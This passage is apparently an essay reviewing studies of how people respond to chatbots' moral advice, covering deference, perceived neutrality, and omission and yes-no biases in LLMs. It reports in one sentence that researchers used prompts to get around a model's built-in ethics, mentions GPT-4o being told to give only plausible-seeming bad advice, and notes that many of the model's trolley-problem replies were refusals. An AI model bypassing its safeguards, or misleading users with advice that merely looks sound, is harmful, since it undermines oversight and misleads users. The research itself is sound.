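Before ChatGPT existed, the same German team tested whether people care how good a moral advisor is (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2021, *Zombies in the Loop?*). Participants imagined, for example, that they were recruiters choosing between a friend and a stranger who seemed more suitable. An advisor told them, without giving reasons, that hiring the friend was or wasn't ethically acceptable. The advice didn't influence participants who read that the advisor was a convicted criminal, but, oddly, it did influence those who read that it was an algorithm imitating convicted criminals. Since they had no reasons to weigh, this looks like deference.

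In their second study, Landes and colleagues let 490 people find out for themselves how good an advisor was. Participants first gave their opinion on an everyday dilemma, either the one about the laptop promised to an uncle or a similar one about a used car. They then tried out "AdviceAI", which they believed was an experimental system but was GPT-4o. The researchers instructed it to give useful advice to half of the participants and advice that only looked useful to the other half. The bad version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant to one participant who asked about teammates who weren't pulling their weight.

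Finally, participants returned to their original dilemma. This time they read four sensible sentences, apparently from AdviceAI, arguing for either the selfish or the generous option, and then answered again.

Participants noticed the difference in quality. After their first two questions, they rated the good version 38 and the bad one −33 on average, on a scale from −50 to 50, and at the end they said they were less willing to follow the bad version. Yet the bad version persuaded them about as well. Selfish advice from either version moved answers about 18 points towards the selfish option. The difference between the effects of selfish and generous advice was about 24 points for the good version and 29 for the bad one. The confidence interval includes an advantage of up to about five points for the good version, so this null result is fairly informative.

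Participants seem not to have relied on AdviceAI's track record. One reason may be that the researchers had asked them to help improve an experimental system by rating its responses, which encourages people to judge each reply on its own. The people in Dietvorst's experiments gave up on a forecasting model after seeing much more ordinary mistakes, but they were deciding whether to use the model at all. Someone whose own chatbot recommended interpretive dance might stop asking it about anything important.

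### Three ways to recommend breaking a promise

The second study did not show why the advice persuaded people. They may have found the reasons good, or they may have noticed only that the advice sounded sensible this time. In their third study, Landes and colleagues used a good advisor throughout and varied the reasons. All 663 participants received selfish advice, in one of three versions. The table shows the support offered for the advice in the laptop dilemma and the average change in people's answers on a 100-point scale.

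| Version | Support for selling the laptop online | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | It is a fair market opportunity, the extra $100 would be useful, and the uncle will probably understand | About 10 points towards the selfish option |
| No reasons | None, only a neutral restatement of the situation | 7 points towards the selfish option |
| Absurd reasons | Laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200, and fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price | 7 points towards the generous option |

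The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that the recommendation was equally persuasive either way. But the published averages imply a gap of about 3 points, with a rough confidence interval from −1 to 7, so good reasons might have added nothing or might have doubled the recommendation's effect. The bridge experiment is better evidence that reasons made no difference, although its dilemma is much less realistic.

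No group in the experiment answered twice without advice, so some of the shift after the bare recommendation may have been drift back towards the middle of the scale. Drift is unlikely to explain all of it, because the people who read about squirrels started in the same position and moved the other way.

That reversal shows that people were reading the advice, since anyone who followed AdviceAI blindly would have followed it even when its reasons were absurd. The researchers hadn't predicted that absurd reasons would push people in the opposite direction, so it would be good to replicate the result before relying on it.

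People's accounts again matched their behaviour poorly. They thought the version with good reasons was better supported and said it had made them rethink their answer more. But all three groups agreed to about the same extent that they would have given the same answer regardless of the advice, even though the advice had moved the groups in different directions.

### The "seems good enough" rule

Landes and colleagues infer that people follow a rule of thumb, "this advice seems good enough". They read the recommendation, look for obvious signs that something is wrong, and move towards it if they find none. The researchers compare this to using an LLM for computer code or an awkward email, where people often check that the output won't obviously backfire without working out whether it is right.

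This explains the combination of results better than the alternatives:

| If people… | Same advice from a worse advisor | Same recommendation without reasons | Same recommendation with absurd reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh the reasons | Works as well | Works less well | Fails |
| Trust the advisor | Works less well | Works as well | Works fairly well |
| Follow advice that seems good enough | Works as well | Works as well | Fails |
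| Result in the studies by Landes and colleagues | Worked as well | Worked about as well | Backfired |

The rule counts as deference, since people adopt the recommendation because the chatbot made it, but it includes a quick check. The check will probably catch obvious faults, such as the squirrels, and miss more subtle ones. For example, "a fair market opportunity" passed the check, although it is a weak reason to break a promise to an uncle.

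People may be less hasty when they can compare several answers. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people each saw three AI advisors respond to eight everyday dilemmas. The researchers had used a questionnaire to measure participants' values and work out which option those values favoured. For someone who cares most about people close to them, one advisor might recommend turning down a promotion to be with the children, another turning it down to stay free for a bigger offer later, and a third taking it because the money would help the family. Participants said they would rather ask the advisor that shared their values but recommended the opposite option (40%) than the one that agreed with them on both values and decision (31%) or only on the decision (29%).

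The researchers suggest that people like to hear an alternative that starts from their own values. But only one of the three advisors recommended the opposite option, so anyone who preferred that option had to choose that advisor. The other two made the same recommendation for different reasons, so comparing them is a better test of whether reasons matter, and participants chose them about equally often. This result is closer than the headline figure to what Krügel's and Landes's teams found.

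### Reasons that people supply themselves

The advice given without reasons may still have implied them. The bare recommendation about the laptop came with a reminder that the uncle had offered $200 and that an online buyer might pay $300, which makes the case for selling online obvious. Similarly, the phrase "sacrifice one life to save five" contains most of the utilitarian argument.

A recommendation may also prompt people to look for the reasons behind it. If a friend says only "don't buy that bike", someone might remember that his ride to work is flat and change his mind for that good reason, even though the friend didn't mention it. Removing the argument from advice therefore can't distinguish him from someone who simply does as the friend says.

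The third study provides some evidence against this objection. People were more likely to say that the version with good reasons raised considerations they hadn't thought of, so they hadn't supplied all of them on their own. But the extra considerations, such as spending the $100 on future upgrades, may have been too weak to matter. A better experiment would also give some people the reasons with no recommendation. If the reasons alone moved people as much as the recommendation alone, deference would look less likely.

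One experiment did find that stated reasons matter. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) had people in Russia answer 18 trolley-type dilemmas, each after hearing an answer they thought came from an AI. For 12 of the dilemmas, the researchers designed the supposed AI's answer to go against accepted moral norms. People conformed more when the answer came with one or two sentences of justification. The effect was large (0.8 standard deviations), but its exact size is uncertain because each group had only about 41 people. The paper's description of its conformity measure is also confusing, which makes the result harder to assess.

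The "seems good enough" rule could still explain this. Someone who hears a robotic voice give a series of strange moral answers without explanation has good reason to suspect a fault. In interviews, people in the group without justifications called the AI a "soulless machine" or guessed that its training was incomplete. A sentence about minimising harm may have been enough to remove that suspicion. If so, reasons matter more when a recommendation looks wrong at first than when it already looks acceptable. The bridge experiment doesn't fit this explanation well either, since pushing a stranger to his death looks wrong to most people, yet they didn't need an argument.

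### Answers to please the experimenter

Participants in the AdviceAI studies answered a question, read advice about it and then answered the same question again. Many could have guessed that the researchers wanted to see whether their answers would change, and moving a slider a few points to be polite takes almost no effort. If participants did this, a bare recommendation would work about as well as a good argument, but even polite people would feel free to ignore absurd advice. Politeness could therefore produce much the same pattern as the "seems good enough" rule.

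Venerina and colleagues had participants give each answer aloud and also write it on an individual form. When six actors posing as fellow participants had agreed on a strange answer, 56% of people's spoken answers differed from their written ones, which suggests that they were going along with the group in public. With the AI, at most 2.6% differed, so people apparently felt little pressure to pretend to agree with a machine. However, the experimenters could see both answers, and participants may still have wanted to please them.

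Lasting changes are also harder to explain as politeness. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, people's ratings were still different two weeks later, though some may have remembered their earlier answers and tried to be consistent. Decisions about real money would be a stricter test. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, discussing a donation with a chatbot had no detectable effect on the donation, but the experiment didn't compare advice with and without reasons. An experiment that gave people advice about their own money, without reasons, would be more useful here.

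### Advice that people want to hear

The third study tested only selfish advice. Landes and colleagues chose it because it had changed answers more in their second study, by an average of 22 points compared with 15 for generous advice. The contrast was sharper in Leib's experiment on dishonesty, where advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest but advice to be honest did not make them more honest, according to the University of Cologne's *When AI Becomes an Accomplice*.

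Someone who would like the extra $100 may want only permission to take it, which a bare recommendation gives him, but he may need more convincing to give it up. In the bridge case, the argument made no difference in either direction, but few people are tempted to push a stranger off a bridge. The third study therefore can't show whether a bare recommendation to keep the promise to the uncle would work as well as one with good reasons.

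## Whether belief in neutrality causes the deference

People who check a chatbot's advice only for obvious faults may do so because they think the chatbot is neutral. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) claims that an "illusion of neutrality" combines with an illusion of understanding to make people more likely to treat a model's advice as definitive. Its evidence is mostly that people see AI as objective, which doesn't show that they follow AI's advice for that reason. Venerina and colleagues also mention belief in AI's objectivity as a possible reason people conform to AI, but they measured conformity, mood and mental effort, not whether participants thought the AI was objective.

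If believing that a chatbot is neutral causes people to defer to it, people who hold that belief should follow its moral advice more than people who don't. Weakening the belief should make them follow the advice less. People should also follow a chatbot more than a human advisor they consider less neutral, if the two seem equally good in other ways.

A correlation between believing a chatbot is neutral and following its moral advice would be weak evidence that the belief causes the deference, because following the advice could also lead people to believe the chatbot is neutral. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes a "spillover effect" in which people felt more favourable towards AI after an LLM had persuaded them, and less favourable if they had resisted. The man with the ticket might similarly call his chatbot neutral because he agrees with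 it. Comparing a machine with a human is also an imperfect test, since the human may seem kinder or less well informed. A better test would change people's belief in the chatbot's neutrality while keeping the chatbot the same.

### Warnings that ChatGPT is biased

The nearest thing to such a test is *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), which concerns economics. It studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that academic economists generally reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants rated their agreement with one such belief from 0 to 4, had a three-round conversation about it with ChatGPT, and then rated it again. The researchers instructed the model, GPT-4.1, to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it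 could without inventing evidence.

Before the conversation, each person saw either a blank waiting screen or one of three warnings, chosen at random:

| Warning | Average fall in agreement with the misconception | Persuasion compared with no warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| AI may have some bias, which companies try to reduce | About 1.17 | About 2% lower (not significant) |
| ChatGPT's training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% lower |
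| The same, plus its maker's links to the other party | 0.86 | 28% lower |

The strongest warning used true facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of the two men together. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and saw him pictured with the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi. The 95% confidence interval for the 28% reduction is 16% to 40%. Among people who had strongly agreed with a misconception, 34.4% of those given no warning completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those given the strongest warning.

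The researchers assigned the warnings at random, so this is good evidence that the partisan warnings caused the drop. Most of the persuasive effect remained, but some people probably didn't believe the warnings. If the strongest warning convinced only half of its readers and had no effect on the rest, it would have reduced persuasion by about 56% among those it convinced.

The general warning is more relevant to the belief that AI is a neutral calculator. Its full wording appears in an earlier version of the paper, DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). The warning was that "no system can be perfectly neutral on all topics" and that people should treat ChatGPT's answers as helpful tools, not as the final word on contested issues. It had no detectable effect on persuasion. Given the standard error, it could have reduced persuasion by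 at most about 17% or increased it by at most about 12%.

That seems to count against the causal claim, but the warning may not have changed what people believed. The warning also reassured them that developers design these systems to give balanced answers, and the short warning that Greussing and colleagues tested in Germany hardly affected perceived objectivity. DiGiuseppe and Robison later asked whether ChatGPT had a left-wing bias, had a right-wing bias or was relatively neutral, so anyone who had come to think it was biased in some other way had no suitable answer.

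### Bias in general and bias against the reader

The partisan warnings told people that ChatGPT was biased against their own side, not just that it wasn't neutral. People might accept moral advice from a source with odd views but reject it from one that favors their opponents.

DiGiuseppe and Robison could have separated these two explanations by warning a fifth group that ChatGPT favoured their *own* party. If people follow ChatGPT because it seems neutral, this warning should also have reduced persuasion. If they only resist a source that is hostile to their party, the warning should not have reduced persuasion and might even have increased it. For example, a Democrat who hears from a left-leaning chatbot that rent control makes housing scarcer has some reason to take the point seriously, because it goes against the chatbot's bias.

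The transcripts also suggest that hostility mattered. The researchers had another LLM compare 2,010 of the conversations in pairs and judge which person argued more and, separately, which was more dismissive. People who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but there was little evidence that they were more dismissive. They defended their views, which the researchers attribute to party loyalty. If they had merely lost a reason to defer, they might have been expected to dismiss ChatGPT's points instead.

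This may have undone the advantage Tomaino found for AI, that people usually see no point in arguing with a machine. Arguing may have seemed more worthwhile once they thought of ChatGPT as a political opponent. But people who find a chatbot unconvincing also have more to argue about, so weaker persuasion may have caused some of the extra arguing, rather than the reverse.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that the warnings worked better on people who had trusted AI more beforehand. If belief in AI's neutrality causes deference, we would expect the warnings to work better on these people, since they presumably believed in it more strongly. But trusting AI is different from thinking it neutral, and tests of whether an effect varies between people are much less sensitive than the main comparison.

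These results are also hard to apply to moral advice. ChatGPT was correcting beliefs on which academic economists broadly agree, so it could offer evidence and expert opinion. There is no similar consensus about whether the man should miss the cup final to help his sister. People might rely more on the advisor's apparent neutrality when they have no facts to check, or they might care less about it because no political party is involved. The researchers expect accusations of partisan bias to matter less on non-political topics such as career advice.

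### Belief in neutrality and false beliefs

Natasha Goel and colleagues (2025) asked people how objective they thought AI was, without trying to change their minds about it. *Artificial Influence?* reports an experiment with 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief, for example that there was widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Each participant talked with GPT-4o for up to five rounds. Some knew they were talking to ChatGPT, while others thought they were talking to an expert on the topic or to a fellow participant who disagreed with them.

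The conversations made people less certain of their false beliefs, and 29% switched to the accurate alternative. Among people who knew they were talking to ChatGPT, those who considered AI more objective or more knowledgeable were not detectably easier to persuade. ChatGPT was no more persuasive when identified by name than when presented as a fellow participant, but it was more persuasive when presented as an expert.

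This goes against the prediction that believers in neutrality will follow a chatbot more, but it isn't decisive. Only part of the sample knew they were talking to ChatGPT, a study can easily miss a modest difference between people within one group, and the conversations were about facts. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025), the lead researcher distinguishes the claim that immigrants commit more crimes than citizens from the view that there is too much immigration. Evidence can directly address the claim about crime, but the view about immigration may depend on what someone considers fair, and most moral advice is closer to that kind of view.

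In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, debaters who believed their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards the opponent's position than those who believed it was human. The confidence interval is wide, from 3% to 83%, and the researchers warn that they can't tell whether the belief or the agreement came first. Some people may have agreed with their opponent and then concluded that it was an AI.

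### Opposing views from a machine

The best evidence that belief in neutrality causes deference comes from research on how people react to opinions they disagree with. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 2,116 people. In each study, everyone read the same message opposing their own view on a topic such as universal healthcare, but some thought an AI had written it and others thought a person or group had.

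People rated the AI as less biased than another participant (4.14 versus 4.64) or an expert (4.21 versus 5.06). They also considered it more informative and less intent on persuading them. In a study about vaccines, participants were more receptive to the opposing view, and more willing to share it or look for more information, when they thought it came from an AI rather than a social media influencer. On gun control, participants were more receptive to an AI than to an advocacy group, and felt slightly warmer towards people on the other side.

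The researchers estimated that the differences in the vaccine study came from perceptions of bias, informativeness and persuasive intent. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) quotes Zakary Tormala as saying that all three made people more willing to engage with the AI's arguments. But the experiments assigned people to a source, not to a perception of it, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from perceived bias alone. The AI was also compared with an influencer and an advocacy group, and many sources would seem more neutral than either. Being receptive to an argument is also different from following it, and the researchers call their evidence that people changed their minds preliminary.

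A later experiment by Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, measured both perceived neutrality and whether people changed their minds. The 554 participants, in Britain and the United States, had negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory. Most debated the theory with Claude Sonnet 4 for three rounds. Some of them thought it was a human (a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker), and others knew it was an AI. A control group talked to the model about the fire service instead.

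The researchers expected the AI label to make the debates more persuasive, partly because they thought a machine would seem more neutral, but the label made them less persuasive. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 among people who knew they were debating an AI and by about 13 points among those who thought they were debating a human. People also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, by about half a standard deviation. In the researchers' statistical model, this difference in perceived neutrality accounted for 3.9 points of the 5.9-point gap between the two groups.

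So people may well be easier to persuade when a source seems neutral, but that won't give AI an advantage over a human who seems more neutral. The human sources here had no obvious stake in vaccines, unlike the influencer and the advocacy group in the studies by Lu and colleagues.

Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, those with a stronger machine heuristic changed their minds more (a correlation of 0.33). This fits the causal claim, but Ballot and colleagues measured the heuristic and perceived neutrality after the debate, when the spillover effect could already have changed people's answers. They also excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, so the people who remained in that group may have been unusually trusting.

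In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) used a similar method with 955 people but didn't restrict the topic to health. They found no significant difference between calling the model an AI and calling it an expert. They attribute the model's persuasiveness to the facts and evidence in its replies rather than any impression that AI is impartial. In the expert group, 21% of people suspected they were talking to an AI, but accounting for this didn't change the result.

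### Advice about freezing eggs

These studies were about facts or public policy. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), a survey experiment with 1,502 American adults, came closer to personal moral advice. Participants read a conversation in which someone asked whether to freeze her eggs so she could have children later. They thought the advice came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The advice was neutral or had a conservative or liberal slant. The conservative version gave priority to starting a family, and the liberal one to reproductive autonomy.

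The researchers predicted that people would see the AI advice as less politically biased than the nurse's, but the ratings didn't differ significantly. People were still slightly more inclined to say the patient should follow the nurse's advice. This suggests they preferred the nurse for some reason other than neutrality.

However, the measure of bias was crude. It ran from 1 (strong right-wing bias) to 5 (strong left-wing bias), with "not biased" in the middle. If half the participants had seen a right-wing bias and half an equal left-wing one, the average would have been the same as if nobody had seen any. Participants were also judging what a fictional patient should do, so the study can't show whether anyone would change their own mind.

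In the same study, people who were more sceptical of medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, and Landrum and colleagues suggest that they may find machines more impartial. But the correlation was weak (0.18) and didn't appear for ChatGPT. Both advisors were machines, so a belief in machines' neutrality alone can't easily explain why scepticism was linked to higher ratings for only one of them.

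### Other reasons to follow a chatbot

In the moral experiments, people followed human advisors at least as much as chatbots. This makes it unlikely that a reputation for neutrality gives chatbots a large overall advantage, but the reputation could still have an effect. Seeming neutral might make a chatbot more persuasive while its lack of human experience makes it less so, and the two effects could cancel out. Participants may also have thought that a "moral advisor" or a stranger with a philosophy PhD was neutral.

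Trust ratings also predict people's behavior poorly, as Landes's and Maier's teams both found. Perceived neutrality could still affect deference independently of trust, but a finding that people rate AI as neutral doesn't show that they follow it more.

People may not want a neutral advisor. Krügel and colleagues cite earlier research in which people facing questions of judgment or taste preferred advisors who resembled them, not necessarily impartial experts. For example, people would rather have a friend than a stranger recommend a film. If moral advice works the same way, a chatbot that seems to share the man's loyalty to his family could influence him more than one that seems to have no loyalties.

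The content of the messages is a good alternative explanation for deference on political questions. Robb Willer's team at Stanford found that messages written by AI were about as persuasive as messages written by people. Nobody had told the readers that an AI was involved, so beliefs about AI can't explain this result. According to Stanford University, readers attributed the persuasiveness of the AI's messages to logical reasoning and clearly presented facts. DiGiuseppe and Robison also partly attribute the influence of AI messages to the volume of information in them. They draw in part on *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people.

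A chatbot's manner may matter too. In *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) report two experiments in which 1,035 people talked to chatbots that opposed their most polarised political views in various communication styles. People's views became less polarised in both experiments. The researchers had reasoned that a pleasant exchange with a machine could have some of the same benefits as one with a person. This explanation doesn't require people to think that the machine is neutral.

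Neither facts nor manner can explain why a single sentence from ChatGPT changed people's judgments about the stranger on the bridge. People might have followed the advice because it relieved them of a hard choice, or because they follow any advice that "seems good enough". Either explanation would also account for why it made little difference whether the advisor was human. Both therefore fit the moral experiments better than belief in neutrality does, although nobody has tested them directly against it.

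### An experiment that would decide it

No published experiment seems to have changed people's belief in a chatbot's neutrality and then measured whether they followed its moral advice. One could do so with an everyday dilemma on which people are divided, such as the Saturday promise. Everyone would know that the advice came from a chatbot. The researchers would randomly decide whether it recommended keeping or breaking the promise, and whether it gave reasons. Before reading it, each participant would see one of five short passages:

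- an unrelated text, for comparison
- an explanation that developers choose a chatbot's values, so another company's chatbot might give different advice
- an explanation that the chatbot has no feelings and nothing to gain from the decision
- a warning that the chatbot often gets facts wrong
- a warning that the chatbot tends to side against people like the reader.

Researchers have already used similar passages. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, some participants read 169 words on the advantages of AI-generated information, and others read 174 words on its faults. But the critical passage mentioned both bias and "absurd claims". People who followed a chatbot less after reading that passage might have come to doubt the chatbot's neutrality or its competence. The new experiment would need to distinguish between these two doubts.

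To avoid the spillover effect, a separate random group would read the passages and rate the chatbot's neutrality and knowledge without ever seeing its advice. The main outcome would be the swing in approval of breaking the promise. If *S* is the swing and *N* is the average neutrality rating, the effect of one point of perceived neutrality is

(*S* with the unrelated text − *S* with the text about values) / (*N* with the unrelated text − *N* with the text about values).

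Suppose the text about developers' values lowers perceived neutrality from 5 to 4 on a seven-point scale and reduces the swing from 30 points to 28. If each further one-point drop in perceived neutrality also reduced the swing by 2 points, people who gave the chatbot the lowest rating, 1, would still have a swing of 22. This calculation assumes that the text affects people only by changing how neutral they think the chatbot is, so the researchers should check that ratings of its knowledge stay the same.

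The explanations predict different changes in the swing:

| If people follow the advice… | Developers choose its values | It gets facts wrong | It sides against people like you | No reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Because the chatbot seems neutral | Smaller | Same | Smaller | Same |
| Because it seems knowledgeable | Same | Smaller | Same | Same |
| Unless it seems hostile | Same | Same | Smaller | Same |
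| Because its reasons are good | Same | Same | Same | Smaller |
| Because it seems good enough, or to escape a hard choice | Same | Same | Same | Same |

If neutrality matters, the text about having nothing to gain should also increase the swing, unless people already think the chatbot has nothing to gain. People will probably fit more than one row, so the size of each change would matter more than its statistical significance.

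If the normal swing is 30 points, a reduction like the 28% that DiGiuseppe and Robison found would be about 8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the experiment would need about 1,000 people for each combination of passage and recommendation, or 10,000 in total. At the $1.25 that Krügel's team paid each participant, that would cost about $12,500, plus payments to the separate rating group and the recruitment company's fees.

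A smaller follow-up could use a real promise to help rule out politeness as an explanation. Participants might agree to share a bonus with a stranger, then get advice from a chatbot when they have the chance to keep all of it.

Existing evidence suggests that the text about developers' values would reduce the swing only slightly, and that the warning about hostility would reduce it more. If so, the man with the ticket would be nearly as likely to follow his chatbot's advice after learning that its developer had given it values.

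## How a chatbot's moral advice differs from a calculation

Deferring to a machine is often sensible. A woman who types 17 × 23 into a pocket calculator and reads 391 doesn't usually check the working, and she would mostly be wasting her time if she did. Her trust is reasonable because the calculator has four features:

1. The same question gets the same answer however she words it. Typing 23 × 17 also gives 391.
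2. The right answer doesn't depend on who built the device. If two companies' calculators disagree, at least one is broken.
3. She can check for errors independently, for example with pencil and paper.
4. The device doesn't adjust its answer to please her. If she was hoping for 400, she still gets 391.

A chatbot could lack all four and still give good moral advice, as a wise grandmother might, but people would then need some other reason to trust it.

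### The same question in different words

Suppose a man hates his job, but the job helps a lot of people. He can ask a chatbot "Should I quit?" or "Should I stay?" An advisor who answers "no" to one should answer "yes" to the other, since the man has to do one or the other. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, used reworded questions like these to compare LLMs with people. They found omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing regardless of the consequences, and yes–no bias, which is a tendency to give one of the two words regardless of what it means in context.

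In the first study, 285 Americans and four models that are now well out of date (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the common good, as when people must save water in a drought (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In the moral dilemmas, the models recommended inaction more often than people did. This was true whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so a deontological outlook can't explain the difference.

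In the other nine cases, the models were more altruistic than people, but their altruism depended heavily on which option required action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

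The omission bias appeared again in two more experiments, with 474 and 491 people, and most of the models leaned towards "no". In the second experiment, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

A bias of this kind could decide what the man with the football ticket does. An answer of "no" would lead him to go to the match if he had asked whether going would be wrong, but to his sister's if he had asked whether it would be all right. He probably wouldn't give much thought to which way he phrased the question.

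The small average gap for people shows that they have no strong shared tendency to say "no", but it doesn't show that each person is consistent. Someone who says "yes" to both versions of a question cancels out someone who says "no" to both. The models' errors were all in the same direction, which matters more when one model advises millions of people.

Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The first had only learned to continue text. The second had been trained further to act as a chatbot. The third, called Centaur, had instead been trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. The evidence comes from a single family of models, but it suggests that the biases arise when developers train a model to behave well.

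A person who rates a chatbot's reply to "Should I quit?" may find it thoughtful. She doesn't see the reply the model would have given to "Should I stay?", so she can't penalise any contradiction between the two. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of replies are not enough to detect these biases.

### Tests of newer models

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of 13 models, some of them more recent. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill the deer humanely is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop the friend. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second, so its answers don't reflect a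 stable view about what should happen to the deer.

To find hard cases, the researchers had an LLM answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept the 218 dilemmas on which these disagreed about the outcome. The results for five of the models were:

| Model | Did nothing both times | Acted both times | Favoured the same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
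| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |

Someone who flipped a coin for every answer would favour the same outcome in 50% of the dilemmas, and a calculator would do so in 100%. These models did much better than the coin, but the worst of the 13, a small model called Gemma-3-12B, did worse, at 44%.

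The figures probably overstate how often an ordinary user would run into the problem. In a random sample of all the dilemmas, including those on which the simulated philosophers agreed, the five models did nothing both times in 7.5% of cases on average, compared with 16.6% in the chosen set. These models also had to answer immediately with a single word. When Lee and colleagues let the other eight models reason step by step before answering, the models' average consistency rose from 64% to 72%. Asking them for a tentative answer, then the best case against it, and then a final answer lowered consistency to 54%, perhaps because the models defended their first answers.

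Doing nothing always meant answering "no" in this test, so a model that simply tended to say "no" would appear to have an omission bias. The 2025 study avoided this flaw. Lee and colleagues also didn't test any people, so nobody knows whether 82% is better or worse than a typical person's result.

ChatGPT had contradicted itself on the trolley problem in 2022, and Himmelreich (2026) returned to the problem in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asking four OpenAI models whether to pull the lever. On 5 March 2026, GPT-4o answered "yes" 30% of the time. Nine days later, the same version of the model answered "yes" to the same prompt 14% of the time. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed the safety filters around the model, but can't rule out other explanations.

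The earlier prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem". When Himmelreich described the case instead, GPT-4o answered "yes" every time. Because 69% of its earlier replies were refusals or gave no clear answer, a user would usually have gone from no useful advice to a confident verdict, rather than from "no" to "yes". In another version, Himmelreich replaced "Should I" with "Is it morally permissible to", and 99% of the answers were "yes". This result is less telling because an act can be permissible without being what one should do.

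Two models that reason before they answer, o3-mini and o3, were much steadier. Across all the wordings, o3-mini always said "yes" to the lever, and o3 did so 86% to 97% of the time. But they weren't as steady on the bridge. When asked with the original prompt whether to push the stranger, o3-mini mostly refused to answer and said "yes" 2% of the time. When the prompt described the case, it said "yes" 71% of the time. So reasoning seems to steady the answers most where the models already lean strongly one way, but people are more likely to want advice about the other cases.

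Seemingly irrelevant changes to a question can also affect a model's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices were highly sensitive to edits as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found that models' choices about whom a self-driving car should spare varied with the language of the question.

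### The same question to a different company's model

If two calculators give different answers to 17 × 23, at least one is faulty, but two chatbots that give different advice about the Saturday promise may both be working as their developers intended.

Chatbots disagree with one another, at least on hard cases. In Lee's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never acted in both versions of a dilemma, while Grok 4.3 acted in both slightly more often than it did nothing in both. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models on dilemmas involving characteristics that discrimination law protects. Every model was biased, but the biases depended on the model and the dilemma. Models that anyone can download favoured marginalised groups more strongly than proprietary models did.

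On party politics, the models' shared lean is more noticeable than their differences. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* describes an analysis from February and March 2026, in which Stephanie Brandl and two colleagues gave several companies' models the questionnaires that Danish candidates fill in before elections. All the models came out at the centre or left of it. The team then created fictional voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

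A general lean to the left can't fully explain those recommendations, because Liberal Alliance is a right-wing, free-market party. The models may recommend parties more often when they have distinctive programmes or appear more often in the training text. A conservative voter could have received poor advice from a chatbot that sounded even-handed and gave voting advice only when asked.

A builder can change a model's political stances, even though the shared lean could suggest that the builder matters less than the text all builders use. In an earlier experiment at the University of Copenhagen (2024), Ilias Chalkidis and Brandl trained a model further on speeches by a right-wing group in the European Parliament and used prompts to get around its built-in ethics. The model's stances moved closer to the group's. Companies can choose different values for their models, but the right answer to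 17 × 23 is 391 however a model is trained.

### Finding the mistakes

Some of a chatbot's advice is easy to check. In Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), researchers gave ChatGPT and Gemini sets of beliefs written to match the positions of Hungarian parties and asked for voting advice. They knew which party each set matched, so they could see when the advice was wrong. They concluded that neither system was a reliable guide to the election.

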